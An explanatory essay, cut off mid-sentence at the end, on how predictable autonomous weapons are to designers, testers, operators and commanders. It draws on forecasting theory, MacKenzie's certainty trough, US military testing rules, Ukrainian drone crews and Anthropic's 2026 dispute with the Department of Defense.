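# Predictable to whom? Designers, testers, operators, commanders and adversaries of autonomous weapons

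## What does it mean for a weapon to be predictable to someone?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A person launches the weapon or switches it on and supplies a general target profile, such as a certain type of radar signal, and whatever matches the profile triggers an attack. So the user does not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Some air-defence systems work this way when they shoot down incoming rockets, as do some loitering weapons, which wait over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 49 existing systems that fit the definition.

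Most of those weapons follow fairly simple written rules. A learned system's behaviour comes partly from training on data. For example, an image-recognition network learns to tell a tank from a bus through a training procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of labelled pictures. The network's rule is whatever those numbers compute, and nobody writes it down. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to use software of this kind and worries mainly about its predictability, because a commander or operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do will struggle to use it within international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict.

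How predictable a weapon is depends on who is trying to predict it. The designer, usually a company, builds the weapon's software and trains it. A tester measures how well the weapon performs, before or after it enters service. The commander plans or decides on the attack, and the operator activates and supervises the weapon. The adversary wants to evade or deceive it, and civilians live in the area it searches. Each of them predicts what the weapon will do using a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves, which may be wrong. A company that has simulated a million engagements may know the weapon's error rates precisely but not this morning's weather over the target, while the operator often knows the weather but not the error rates.

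### A relation with four places

A weapon's predictability to an observer is how accurately that observer can forecast a stated kind of behaviour, in stated conditions, with the information they have. The claim "the seeker is predictable" is incomplete because it leaves out the observer, the behaviour, the conditions and the information (a seeker is the part of a weapon that finds the target and steers towards it). A complete claim, which someone could check, would be "An operator who has read the test summary can forecast, to within one percentage point, how often the seeker will attack decoys in clear weather over open ground." Changing any of the four elements can make a true claim false.

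The idea that access to a machine's workings depends on the person and the time has a source in the philosophy of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's own nature makes such knowledge impossible. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no human could examine every step.

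Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it unclear which elements matter in the definition. A scientist can know every step of a computation if it is divided into a few large ones, and the opacity then disappears, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each of them matters. He instead treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Degrees suit weapons well because a tester with logs of ten thousand runs and an operator with a two-page card both lack full knowledge but differ enormously in how much they know. However, Beisbart's definition refers to humans in general, and a definition for weapons must still refer to a particular observer.

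With learned systems, even the designer may be unable to follow the steps. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies Humphreys's notion to large language models and observes that neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps behind an output. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from any limitation of the observer. If that is right, the designer can't read the weapon's reasoning any more than the soldier can, but does have test results and knowledge of the training data. Somebody may still be able to predict the results of a process that nobody can follow, because a forecast concerns only the results.

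Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone asking whether a machine-learning system is interpretable should always say to whom. They distinguish six roles, and one of their scenarios is an order to kill or capture a target whom a machine-learning system has helped to recognise. A human commander gives the order, so the system is decision support and not an autonomous weapon. The "creators" are employees of the allied militaries and their contractors. Military analysts are the "operators", and the mission commander is the "executor", who decides based on what the analysts pass on. The "decision-subject" is the target, or whoever the system mistakes for the target. The "data-subjects" are people whose records were used to train the system, such as the target's associates.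 Tribunal jurors, as "examiners", may review the order afterwards.

The roles also bring conflicting goals. A commander wants to decide well, while an enemy wants to know how to avoid detection. Two of the roles are too broad for discussing predictability. The decision-subject covers both the real enemy, who would use a forecast to defeat the weapon, and the bystander whom the system mistakes for an enemy, who would use it to keep out of the weapon's way. The examiner likewise covers both the engineer who tests for safety before deployment and the tribunal that reviews what happened. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such lists confuse what people know with what they need, and that they treat roles as fairly static. That is a good reason to keep Humphreys's reference to time, since an operator after three months in the field is a different observer from the one who finished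 training, despite having the same job title.

Predictability also depends on which behaviour an observer is trying to forecast. It could be a single shot (will the weapon fire at this vehicle?), the class of target (does it ever fire at ambulances?) or the overall effects (what will be destroyed by the end of the day, and who will be hurt?). Being able to forecast one of these does not mean being able to forecast the others. The ICRC draws a related distinction between predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the weapon works, and in a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. In its example, an anti-personnel landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because it goes off whenever something above a certain weight presses on it, but highly unpredictable in the broad sense because nobody knows who will step on it or when. Similarly, the user of a loitering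 anti-radar weapon may be quite sure that it attacks only one type of radar signal and still not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians are nearby.

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, and they stress that the "predictability problem" covers correct outcomes as well as errors. Even a system with no design fault may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and impossible to foresee at the time of deployment. An anti-radar weapon that strikes the right type of radar on the roof of a building full of people would be an example, though a tester who counted only misidentifications would record it as a success.

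The ICRC says that a weapon's predictability depends on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and how complex its task is, as well as on its design. A weapon that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a town. Average performance can hide this variation. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine six self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse on more winding roads, another does worse in thicker fog, and two more are affected by both. The failures of the last two can't be predicted from road or fog. A passenger who knew only the average would rate all six alike, but one who also knew how road and fog affected each system could often tell from the conditions whether to get in. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions in which one can predict valid operation the "validity envelope". The military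 counterpart is the operating envelope, which covers the targets, terrain, weather and interference for which test results are claimed to hold.

Information is the last place to fill, and here Zhou and colleagues contribute a formal definition. Some things look unpredictable only until a better method turns up, so they define unpredictability relative to a set of forecasting methods that a given budget of data, time and computing power can buy:

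unpredictability = the minimum, over all forecasts q within the budget, of the expected penalty S(q, v)

Here v is what turns out to happen (whether the system's output was right, or safe), and S is a scoring rule that penalises a forecast more the further it was from the truth. One of their cases shows how much forecasts about the same agents improve when the forecaster knows more. Software agents competed at navigation tasks, and the aim was to forecast whether an agent would succeed. The penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Forecasts based on the overall success rate of all agents scored 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and using the agent's identity plus three facts about the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance, lowered it to 0.154.

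A forecaster in this scheme can also be a program. Zhou and colleagues describe "assessors", separate models that learn from test results to predict where another system will fail, and *PredictaBoard* (2025) adapts the same formal definition to language models. In one data-cleaning task, rejecting the cases in which an assessor gave a language model less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. A tester could build a similar assessor for a weapon, but it would help the operator only if its warnings arrived in time.

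### Reliability, understandability and foreseeability

Debates about military AI often use one term for several properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of "transparency". Predictability needs to be distinguished from three related properties.

Reliability is how often a weapon does what it is meant to do, so a weapon that always fails in the same way is unreliable but predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), which compiled definitions for a panel that included defence experts, separates the two terms because failure can be predictable. In the navigation contest, an agent called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru, but forecasters found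 it much harder to say when Sparklemotion would succeed. Someone who has to decide in advance where to use an agent might reasonably prefer Juohmaru. That choice is harder to accept for a weapon, because a predictable failure is harmless only if someone acts on the prediction.

Understandability is how far an observer can explain *why* the weapon does what it does. The standard pairing of this term with predictability in the weapons debate appears in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Holland Michel starts from two demands on AI, that it should do what people expect and that it should do so for intelligible reasons. Either demand can be met without the other. An operator may know from long records that a seeker makes more mistakes in snow, and plan accordingly, without knowing what in the network causes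 them. A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand, but understanding it does not help to predict who will set it off.

*Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, describes "significant ambiguity" about what "predictability" and "understandability" mean for an intelligent system. Holland Michel asks what level of each is appropriate in a given instance of use, rather than looking for one universal threshold, and he follows both through the development, use and assessment of military AI. Different people make predictions at each of those stages, so his approach implicitly raises the question of "to whom". How much understanding the law requires in addition to prediction is still disputed. The first question listed in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

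Legal foreseeability is a norm about what a person should have foreseen, whereas predictability concerns what the person could in fact forecast with the knowledge they had. Suppose a warning about snow sits in an annex to the test report and the commander never opens it. The weapon's errors in snow were unpredictable to that commander, but a court might still call them foreseeable if it holds that a diligent commander would have read the annex. For civil liability, Zhou and colleagues suggest asking whether any available diligent method could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designers had in mind. The law of war's standard for commanders is worded differently and raises separate disputes.

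### Missing information and wrong models

An observer can forecast badly because they lack some fact about the present situation, or because they have the facts but draw the wrong forecast from them. A standard identity in information theory separates these two sources of error exactly.

Suppose an observer gives a probability to each thing the weapon might do, and then one of those things happens. The logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened. Someone who gave it 90% loses about 0.11, and someone who gave it 10% loses about 2.3. Someone who gave it 0%, who was certain that the weapon would never do such a thing, suffers an infinite loss. Write *p* for the true probabilities given everything the observer knows about the situation, and *q* for the observer's own probabilities. Then, on average over many cases:

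expected loss = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

The entropy, H(*p*), is the uncertainty that remains even when the observer makes the best possible use of their information. It represents missing information, though part of it may be pure chance, which no further information would remove. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, in which a forecaster who knows the bias exactly still loses 0.61 per toss on average. The divergence, D(*p* ‖ *q*), represents a wrong mental model and is the observer's extra loss because *q* differs from *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the observer's probabilities are the true ones.

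The formal definition by Zhou and colleagues uses the *best* forecast possible within the budget. It therefore describes how predictable the system could be to someone with those resources, and leaves out the additional loss when a real person uses them badly. That loss can matter a great deal to soldiers with a weapon in front of them.

Suppose a seeker attacks a decoy in 0.5% of encounters in clear weather and 12% of encounters in snow, and that it snows in 13% of encounters. The average error rate is then 0.87 × 0.5% + 0.13 × 12%, or about 2%. The designer knows the error rate for each kind of weather and how often it snows, but cannot see the weather at the front. The operator can see that it is snowing, but has only the 2% figure from the data sheet.

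The designer doesn't know whether it is snowing, so the designer's best forecast for the next encounter is a 2% chance of error. The operator also forecasts 2%. Over 100 encounters in snow, the operator expects 2 errors and gets 12. Only someone with both the designer's table and the operator's view of the sky would have forecast 12.

| Observer | Has the table | Sees the weather | Forecast when it snows | Loss from missing information | Loss from wrong model | Total loss |
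|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | yes | no | 2% | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Operator | no | yes | 2% | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.098 |
| The two together | yes | yes | 12% | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |

(The losses are averages per encounter over all weather.)

The designer and the operator make the same forecast and have the same total loss, but they need different remedies. A weather report would reduce the designer's loss to 0.075. It would not help the operator, who already knows it is snowing and needs the error table. The table is also information in the everyday sense, but in the identity "information" means only facts about the present encounter, and knowledge of how the weapon responds to those facts belongs to the model. The distinction is useful because facts about the weather come from the field at the time of use, whereas the error table comes from the test range, months or years before.

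Even together, the two cannot do better than 0.075 with the information they have. They can forecast the error rate very well, but they forecast single shots poorly because they know only that about 12 of the next 100 encounters in snow will go wrong, not which 12.

The gap of 0.023 looks small because errors are rare and most encounters happen in clear weather. In snow alone, the operator's loss is 0.49 per encounter, compared with 0.37 for someone who knows the table. Logarithmic loss also measures only forecast quality, not the consequences of attacking the wrong object.

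Ordinary experience may not correct the operator either. Over 1,000 encounters, the seeker makes about 16 errors in the 130 in snow and about 4 in the 870 in clear weather. These 20 errors give a rate of 2%, the figure on the data sheet. An operator who keeps a running total will find that figure confirmed, and will notice that nearly four in five of the errors happened in snow only by sorting them by weather.

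Since neither observer can reach 12% alone, it makes sense to consider the people and the machine together. Taddeo and colleagues recommend that governance centre on human-machine teams and not only on AI systems. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armies should look beyond the model's reliability to its "cognitive fit" within such a team. In the snow example, however, the person with the error table works for the designer and will usually be nowhere near the team during the attack, so the operator needs to receive the table beforehand, in a form they can apply to the weather they see.

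Showing the operator more of the situation is not enough either. If the operator works in a windowless shelter, with no view of the weather and only the 2% figure, then 2% is the best forecast anyone could make from there, and the whole loss of 0.098 comes from missing information. If a camera then shows the snow but the operator still forecasts 2%, the total loss is still 0.098, but 0.023 of it now comes from a wrong model, because the operator can see the snow but does not know how to use that fact.

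## What do designers know about a weapon, and what does the field know better?

In the snow example, the designer had a table of error rates, while the operator could see the sky. The table is one of several things that usually stay inside the company, each supporting a different kind of forecast.

A designer who can inspect the training data may find that 40,000 pictures show vehicles on dry roads and only 300 show vehicles in snow. The designer then has reason to expect trouble in snow before anyone flies the weapon there, but can't tell from the counts how many errors it will make. The weapon may also be unreliable on dry roads, because the 40,000 pictures could come from a handful of videos shot on the same afternoon.

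The designer also has the versions that the company discarded. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a company that trains the same network ten times gets ten slightly different networks, of which it ships one. All ten may score 98% on the test pictures and still disagree about a burnt-out tank or a tractor under a tarpaulin. Where they disagree, the training data did not determine the answer, and the designer should be wary of what the shipped version will do. A customer who receives only that version can't make the comparison.

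Failure logs record the errors a weapon makes in simulations and trials, and the conditions in which they occur. The table of error rates comes from these logs, which designers can also use to forecast how often the weapon will fail in any condition that the trials included.

The designer can also see the network's internal scores. A recognition network typically gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the weapon treats the object as a target if the score passes a chosen threshold. Suppose the trial pictures contain 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles. With the threshold at 0.5, the seeker picks out 95 of the tanks and 30 of the other vehicles. At 0.8, it picks out 80 tanks and 5 others. The designer can use the scores to forecast the effect of a new threshold and to see which correct answers only just passed. But a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. To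 find the actual chance, the designer has to collect the cases that scored about 0.9 and count the correct ones, and the result may not hold in other conditions.

Finally, the designer has the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusted. Anyone with the weights can run the network on any picture and see its output. They can also calculate which small changes to a picture would change that output, which is one reason to keep the weights from an opponent.

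Designers may have all this without having studied it. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies developing AI, in fields from healthcare to vehicles. All five companies worried about whether their developers could see how their systems worked, but only three had taken clear action. The sample is tiny and the interviews are old, so they can't show how weapons companies behave today, but they are a reason to ask what a designer has examined.

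### Any input, but which one?

A designer who has the network's weights and the exact images that reached the seeker can reproduce its decision, provided that the software has no deliberate randomness and the designer's computer handles the numbers as the weapon's chip did. If the seeker follows a target over time, the designer needs the whole video, not one frame. After an accident, the designer can therefore establish almost exactly what the network did. The designer can't use this method to predict the decision before an attack, because the images don't exist yet.

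Designers have to test on a sample of images because they cannot try every possible one. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all of them are noise, but those that look like something are still far too numerous to check.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe the usual way to get a test score, which is to split the collected data at random into training and test sets. Both sets then come from the same places, seasons and cameras. If all the pictures come from two summers at one range, the score predicts performance well for a third summer there but poorly for a winter somewhere else.

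Their white paper asserts most of its risks without measuring them, but it identifies two ways a war can make the data out of date. The surroundings may look more and more different as the fighting continues. The right answer may also change, for instance when an army adopts new uniforms or a legal definition shifts, so that the same kind of picture needs a different label. Rerunning the old tests would not reveal either change.

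Some changes are easier for a designer to account for than others. The designer in the snow example already has an error rate for each kind of weather. If a hard winter raises the share of snowy encounters from 13% to 60%, the designer needs only the new share to update the forecast: 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 12% = 7.4%.

Now suppose the enemy starts hanging a new kind of netting over its vehicles, and 20% of encounters involve it. The other 80% still have an average error rate of about 2%, which adds 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The designer has no error rate for the netted vehicles. It could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 1.6% to 21.6%. An engineer may have a good hunch about netting, but the trial results don't narrow that range. The company could photograph netted vehicles and test the network on them if someone told it about the netting.

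### The certainty trough

A careful designer knows about these gaps, but the people who receive the designer's figures may not. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this problem in an older technology, the guidance of nuclear missiles. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile in war, so any figure for a missile's accuracy in a real attack is inferred from test flights. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) found that the people who produced the accuracy figures doubted them more than the people who only used them.

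He drew the pattern as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the technical work. Uncertainty is fairly high among the producers, drops among people who are committed to the programme but take the figures from others, and rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or back a rival technology. The dip in the middle is the "certainty trough". Barry Goldwater belongs at the far end. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), recounts that he had long been sceptical of missiles and made their accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

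An engineer who worked on an accuracy figure remembers which test flights the team discounted and which corrections were partly guesswork. A war planner gets the figure in a table, without that knowledge, and needs a figure to make plans. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) later applied the idea to technology in general. MacKenzie writes that several pieces of research suggest a more complicated relationship than one might expect, in which those closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it.

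MacKenzie's curve is schematic, so it doesn't measure how much more the producers doubted. His interviews also took place under unusual constraints, which Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018) discuss in *STS and its Challenging Obligations*. Classification rules, backed by harsh criminal penalties, limited what people in the nuclear weapons complex could tell him, and they were careful to respect the rules. Some may have had doubts, or grounds for confidence, that they could not mention. MacKenzie belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, but he felt that accepting his interviewees' hospitality made it unethical to denounce them. The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised the book for failing to condemn the enterprise. These limits don't make the finding wrong, but they do mean that the trough is an interpretation of guarded conversations.

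Later work on climate models supports part of it. *The Construction of Global Warming* (Demeritt 2001) describes how the promise of prediction attracts "downstream" users, which fits the confident middle of the curve. But the modellers were divided. Purists saw a model as a way to explore hypotheses, while pragmatists thought its output was ready for policy advice. Producers can also doubt a model without rejecting it. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them", yet she relies on them.

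Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them. She found it hard to distinguish the models' producers from their users, partly because many sites contribute to each model. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. If she is right, modellers' own doubts are not a dependable guide to a model's faults.

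The mechanism works less well for learned systems. The missile engineer could doubt a particular correction because a colleague had chosen it, but nobody chose the individual weights of a network. People did choose the data and the type of model, but *On the meaning of uncertainty for ethical AI* (2023) argues that in most AI projects the modellers don't understand the foundational judgements in their own models well, and the users understand them even less. A designer who lacks that understanding may have only a general unease to pass on, which is much less useful to a commander than a specific warning such as "we never tested this under netting".

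Users may also remain overconfident. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* summarises research on how finer detail, better graphics and more precise numbers make a representation look more certain than the thing it represents. A sharp box around a vehicle, labelled "0.93", would have that effect. Showing the uncertainty beside the number may help, but *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review, finds clearer evidence about how individuals respond to such disclosures than about how institutions do. It also leaves open whether people become overconfident in the stated uncertainty instead.

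### What a drone crew can find out

The crews who fly attack drones in Ukraine may resemble Lahsen's observant users. Some of these drones have machine-vision terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of the flight. The pilot flies by video and marks a target. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the onboard software looks for the marked object in each new frame and keeps steering towards it. Such a drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has picked the target, but the crew still has to predict what the software will do on its own.

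The way this guidance works suggests that a crew is well placed to learn how far from the target jamming usually starts, and therefore how long the software has to steer without a pilot. The crew may also notice the lock slipping from a vehicle to a hedge or a shadow, or a tracker that worked well against green fields becoming less reliable once the leaves fall. Only Ukrainian crews' flight records could show how much of this they have learned, and how quickly.

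Ten flights are often enough for a crew to suspect a large drop in its drones' hit rate. Suppose the drones normally hit 7 times in 10, and new camouflage cuts that to 4 in 10. The crew then has a 63% chance of getting four hits or fewer in its next ten flights, compared with about 5% if nothing had changed. A manufacturer looking at a six-month average over many units might see hardly any change, particularly if the new camouflage has appeared in only one sector.

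A manufacturer is better placed than a crew to know a weapon's rare failures across all conditions. If the software switches to the wrong vehicle once in 200 flights, a crew that has flown 50 times has a 78% chance of never having seen it happen, while a manufacturer with good records of 10,000 flights would have about 50 cases to study. An operator's experience is therefore a poor basis for confidence that a weapon never attacks ambulances. The crew is still better placed to know the common failures in today's conditions.

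Both kinds of learning depend on someone seeing what happened. The software takes over when the video link is likely to fail, so the crew may not know what the drone struck unless a second drone is watching. If the drone misses, people on the ground may be unable to tell whether a gust of wind pushed it off course or the software lost its lock on the target. An onboard record could show which happened, but an attack drone usually destroys that record when it explodes.

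A crew's report that a drone "misses in snow" gives the manufacturer little to work with. The last seconds of video, with the date, height and software version, are much more useful because they come close to the input the designer was missing, and the designer can run the network on them again. If the manufacturer then retrains the network and sends out an update, the new version may cope with snow but behave differently in some other way. Part of what the crew has learned about the drone would then be out of date, even though the drone has improved.

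Manufacturers' claims about hit rates need similar care. If a crew launches 100 drones, loses 40 before the software locks on, and hits with 48 of the other 60, the manufacturer can truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate after lock-on, but the crew's hit rate per launch is 48%. A documented success rate would cover every launch, be reported with the conditions, and come from someone other than the seller.

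### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, clashed publicly with a military customer, the US Department of Defense, over whether a model was dependable enough. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would not support the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets.

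Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he said that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, which don't yet exist. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to improve reliability, and that the Department had not accepted.

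By Amodei's account, the Department would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use" and removed safeguards in the two disputed areas. He said it had threatened to drop Anthropic from its systems, designate the company a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei is a party to the dispute, and this is his version of the Department's position. TechCentral.ie later reported that the government had penalised Anthropic for its refusal and that the company planned to go to court. The article calls the penalty a fine, which was not among the threats Amodei had listed. It also quotes a further statement in which Amodei again gave reliability as the reason for the weapons exception.

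There is a reasonable case for the Department's demand. Amodei himself accepts that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A military knows its missions and enemies better than a software supplier does, and it can run its own trials. A contractual ban may also outlast the weakness that justified it, because models improve quickly. But a company has good reason to refuse to supply its product for a use in which it expects the product to fail, especially when the people a failure would harm have no say in the contract.

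The dispute fits MacKenzie's curve only loosely, although it appears to have a doubtful producer and a more confident user. "Any lawful use" is a demand about who decides, and an official could make it while privately agreeing that no current model is ready to control a weapon. Anthropic's motives were not purely technical, since alongside its objection about weapons it objected to domestic surveillance on grounds of democratic values.

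In his February statement, Amodei gave no error rates and named no weapon or test conditions. Claude is a general-purpose model, and what Anthropic knows about it would not automatically apply to a weapon that someone else built around it, with sensors and targets the company might never see. Amodei's claim about reliability is plausible as a broad warning, but to check it for a particular weapon, someone would have to specify the task and the acceptable error rate, then run trials.

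## What does testing establish, and how does it reach the people who use the weapon?

Testers who run such trials learn how often a weapon fails over a sample of conditions. Suppose a seeker picks the right vehicle in all of 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. This claim holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and the tester still can't be sure what the weapon will do in its next engagement.

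An official deciding whether to buy 5,000 of these weapons can use the figure directly, because it implies at most about 50 expected failures if soldiers use them all in conditions similar to the trials. A commander can use it to compare two weapons or to decide how many to launch. It helps the operator least, because the operator wants to know whether the seeker will recognise one particular vehicle half hidden by a hedge. The operator can't learn that from a rate for all 300 trials together, though a separate rate for partly hidden vehicles would help.

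Test results matter more when the operator can't step in. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in its performance. A loitering weapon that has lost its radio link is only under indirect control. The operator's trust in it then comes from earlier trials and training, and may be mistaken if the weapon has flown into conditions the trials didn't cover.

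### What testers can't see

A tester may know less about the weapon than its designer does. A company may treat its network and training data as trade secrets and deliver a sealed unit, so the tester sees only what the weapon attacks. The tester then can't distinguish a hundred correct attacks in which the target's score barely passed the threshold from a hundred in which it passed easily, though the first result should be much more worrying. Without the training data, the tester also can't check whether the test pictures are near-copies of pictures the network was trained on.

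A test range may be dry and empty of civilians, and may use the same few old hulks as targets year after year. Suppose the 300 trials were really 30 passes at each of ten vehicles, and the seeker either always recognises a given vehicle or never does. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1% to 26%.

However, a tester can know more than the designer in two respects. Testers can try the network on pictures they have withheld from the designer, so nobody could have tuned it to them, and they can have ordinary soldiers rather than company engineers operate the weapon.

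### The American rules for testing AI

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) builds both of these advantages into its procedures for operational testing, which is testing in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use the system. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both measure performance in the same way. Testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It shares no items with the other three, mixes familiar kinds of input with new ones, and allows for erroneous ones.

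The programme manager must make sure that testers get the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations also advise on the purchase contract, so that it gives them access to the model's structure, trained weights and training methods. It makes sense to settle this in the contract, because a company has little reason to hand over its network after the sale. But a tester's knowledge may then depend on terms negotiated years earlier.

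Under the manual, testers must also evaluate how far the user "can predict and interpret actions" of the system across its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope. This is nearly the same as asking how predictable the weapon is to its operator. The manual gives no measure or pass mark, but a tester could devise a measure. For example, the tester could stop 50 recordings of test encounters just before the seeker chooses, ask operators how likely it is to attack, and score their forecasts against what happened. If the designer forecast the same recordings, the difference between the scores would show how much of the designer's knowledge the operators lacked.

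The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The department's developmental testers, who test systems still being built, acknowledge on their web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. They issued a guidebook for AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another for autonomous systems that September.

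The department is already working with some of the excluded software. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 378 military uses of AI. Those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks by itself and usually relies on a generative model. An agentic system need not be a weapon, but if one became part of a weapon, the manual would have no procedures for testing it.

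The rules may soon change because, according to GAO, the department planned as of March 2026 to revise its testing policies by the end of the year. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists no replacement for the instruction under which the manual was issued.

### A smaller testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. The military services conduct the tests, and the office oversees them and reports independently to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilian posts, and by January 2026 it was back up to 45. Sources differ on its size before the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives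 94 employees, the areas listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts, and an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gives 126, citing GAO.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended, so staff shortages don't explain the whole drop. But the reorganisation eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and the remaining staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare. This is a serious problem for weapons with onboard guidance, because jamming is often why they need it. The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field.

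Hegseth's order called the abolished functions redundant, and he later said that the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait two years for a drone that a trial would have approved anyway are worse off. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons will arrive with undocumented shortfalls, but did not confirm any cases. The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, since a smaller office will also find fewer faults.

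The department now plans to rely more on evidence from use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that in October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote that the choice of which systems to expand would depend on performance in competitions, exercises and combat. Combat provides conditions that no test range can reproduce, but the evaluator cannot control which engagements make up the sample and often cannot see what the weapon hit.

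Competitions can also overstate the winner's performance. Suppose 20 drone designs are equally good, each with a true hit rate of 70%, and each gets ten attempts. There is a 96% chance that at least one design scores nine or more hits. A buyer who picked that design and told its operators to expect 90% would be misleading them, because the extra hits were luck. Fresh trials of the winner would correct the figure at little expense.

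### From a bomb test to a planner's table

Militaries have long turned test results into a form planners can use. The United States does this for conventional munitions through its Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals, which are now mostly software. The real figures are not public, so the following example uses invented numbers and a simplified method.

Engineers explode a warhead on a stand surrounded by panels and measure the size, speed and direction of the fragments. Others drop bombs on a range and measure how far from the aim point they land. Analysts combine the fragment data with a model of the target to calculate how close a bomb must land to disable it. The planner needs none of these details, and only enters a target, a warhead, a fuze and a method of delivery to get an expected effect.

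Suppose the target is a parked truck and half of all bombs land within 5 metres of the aim point. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, then

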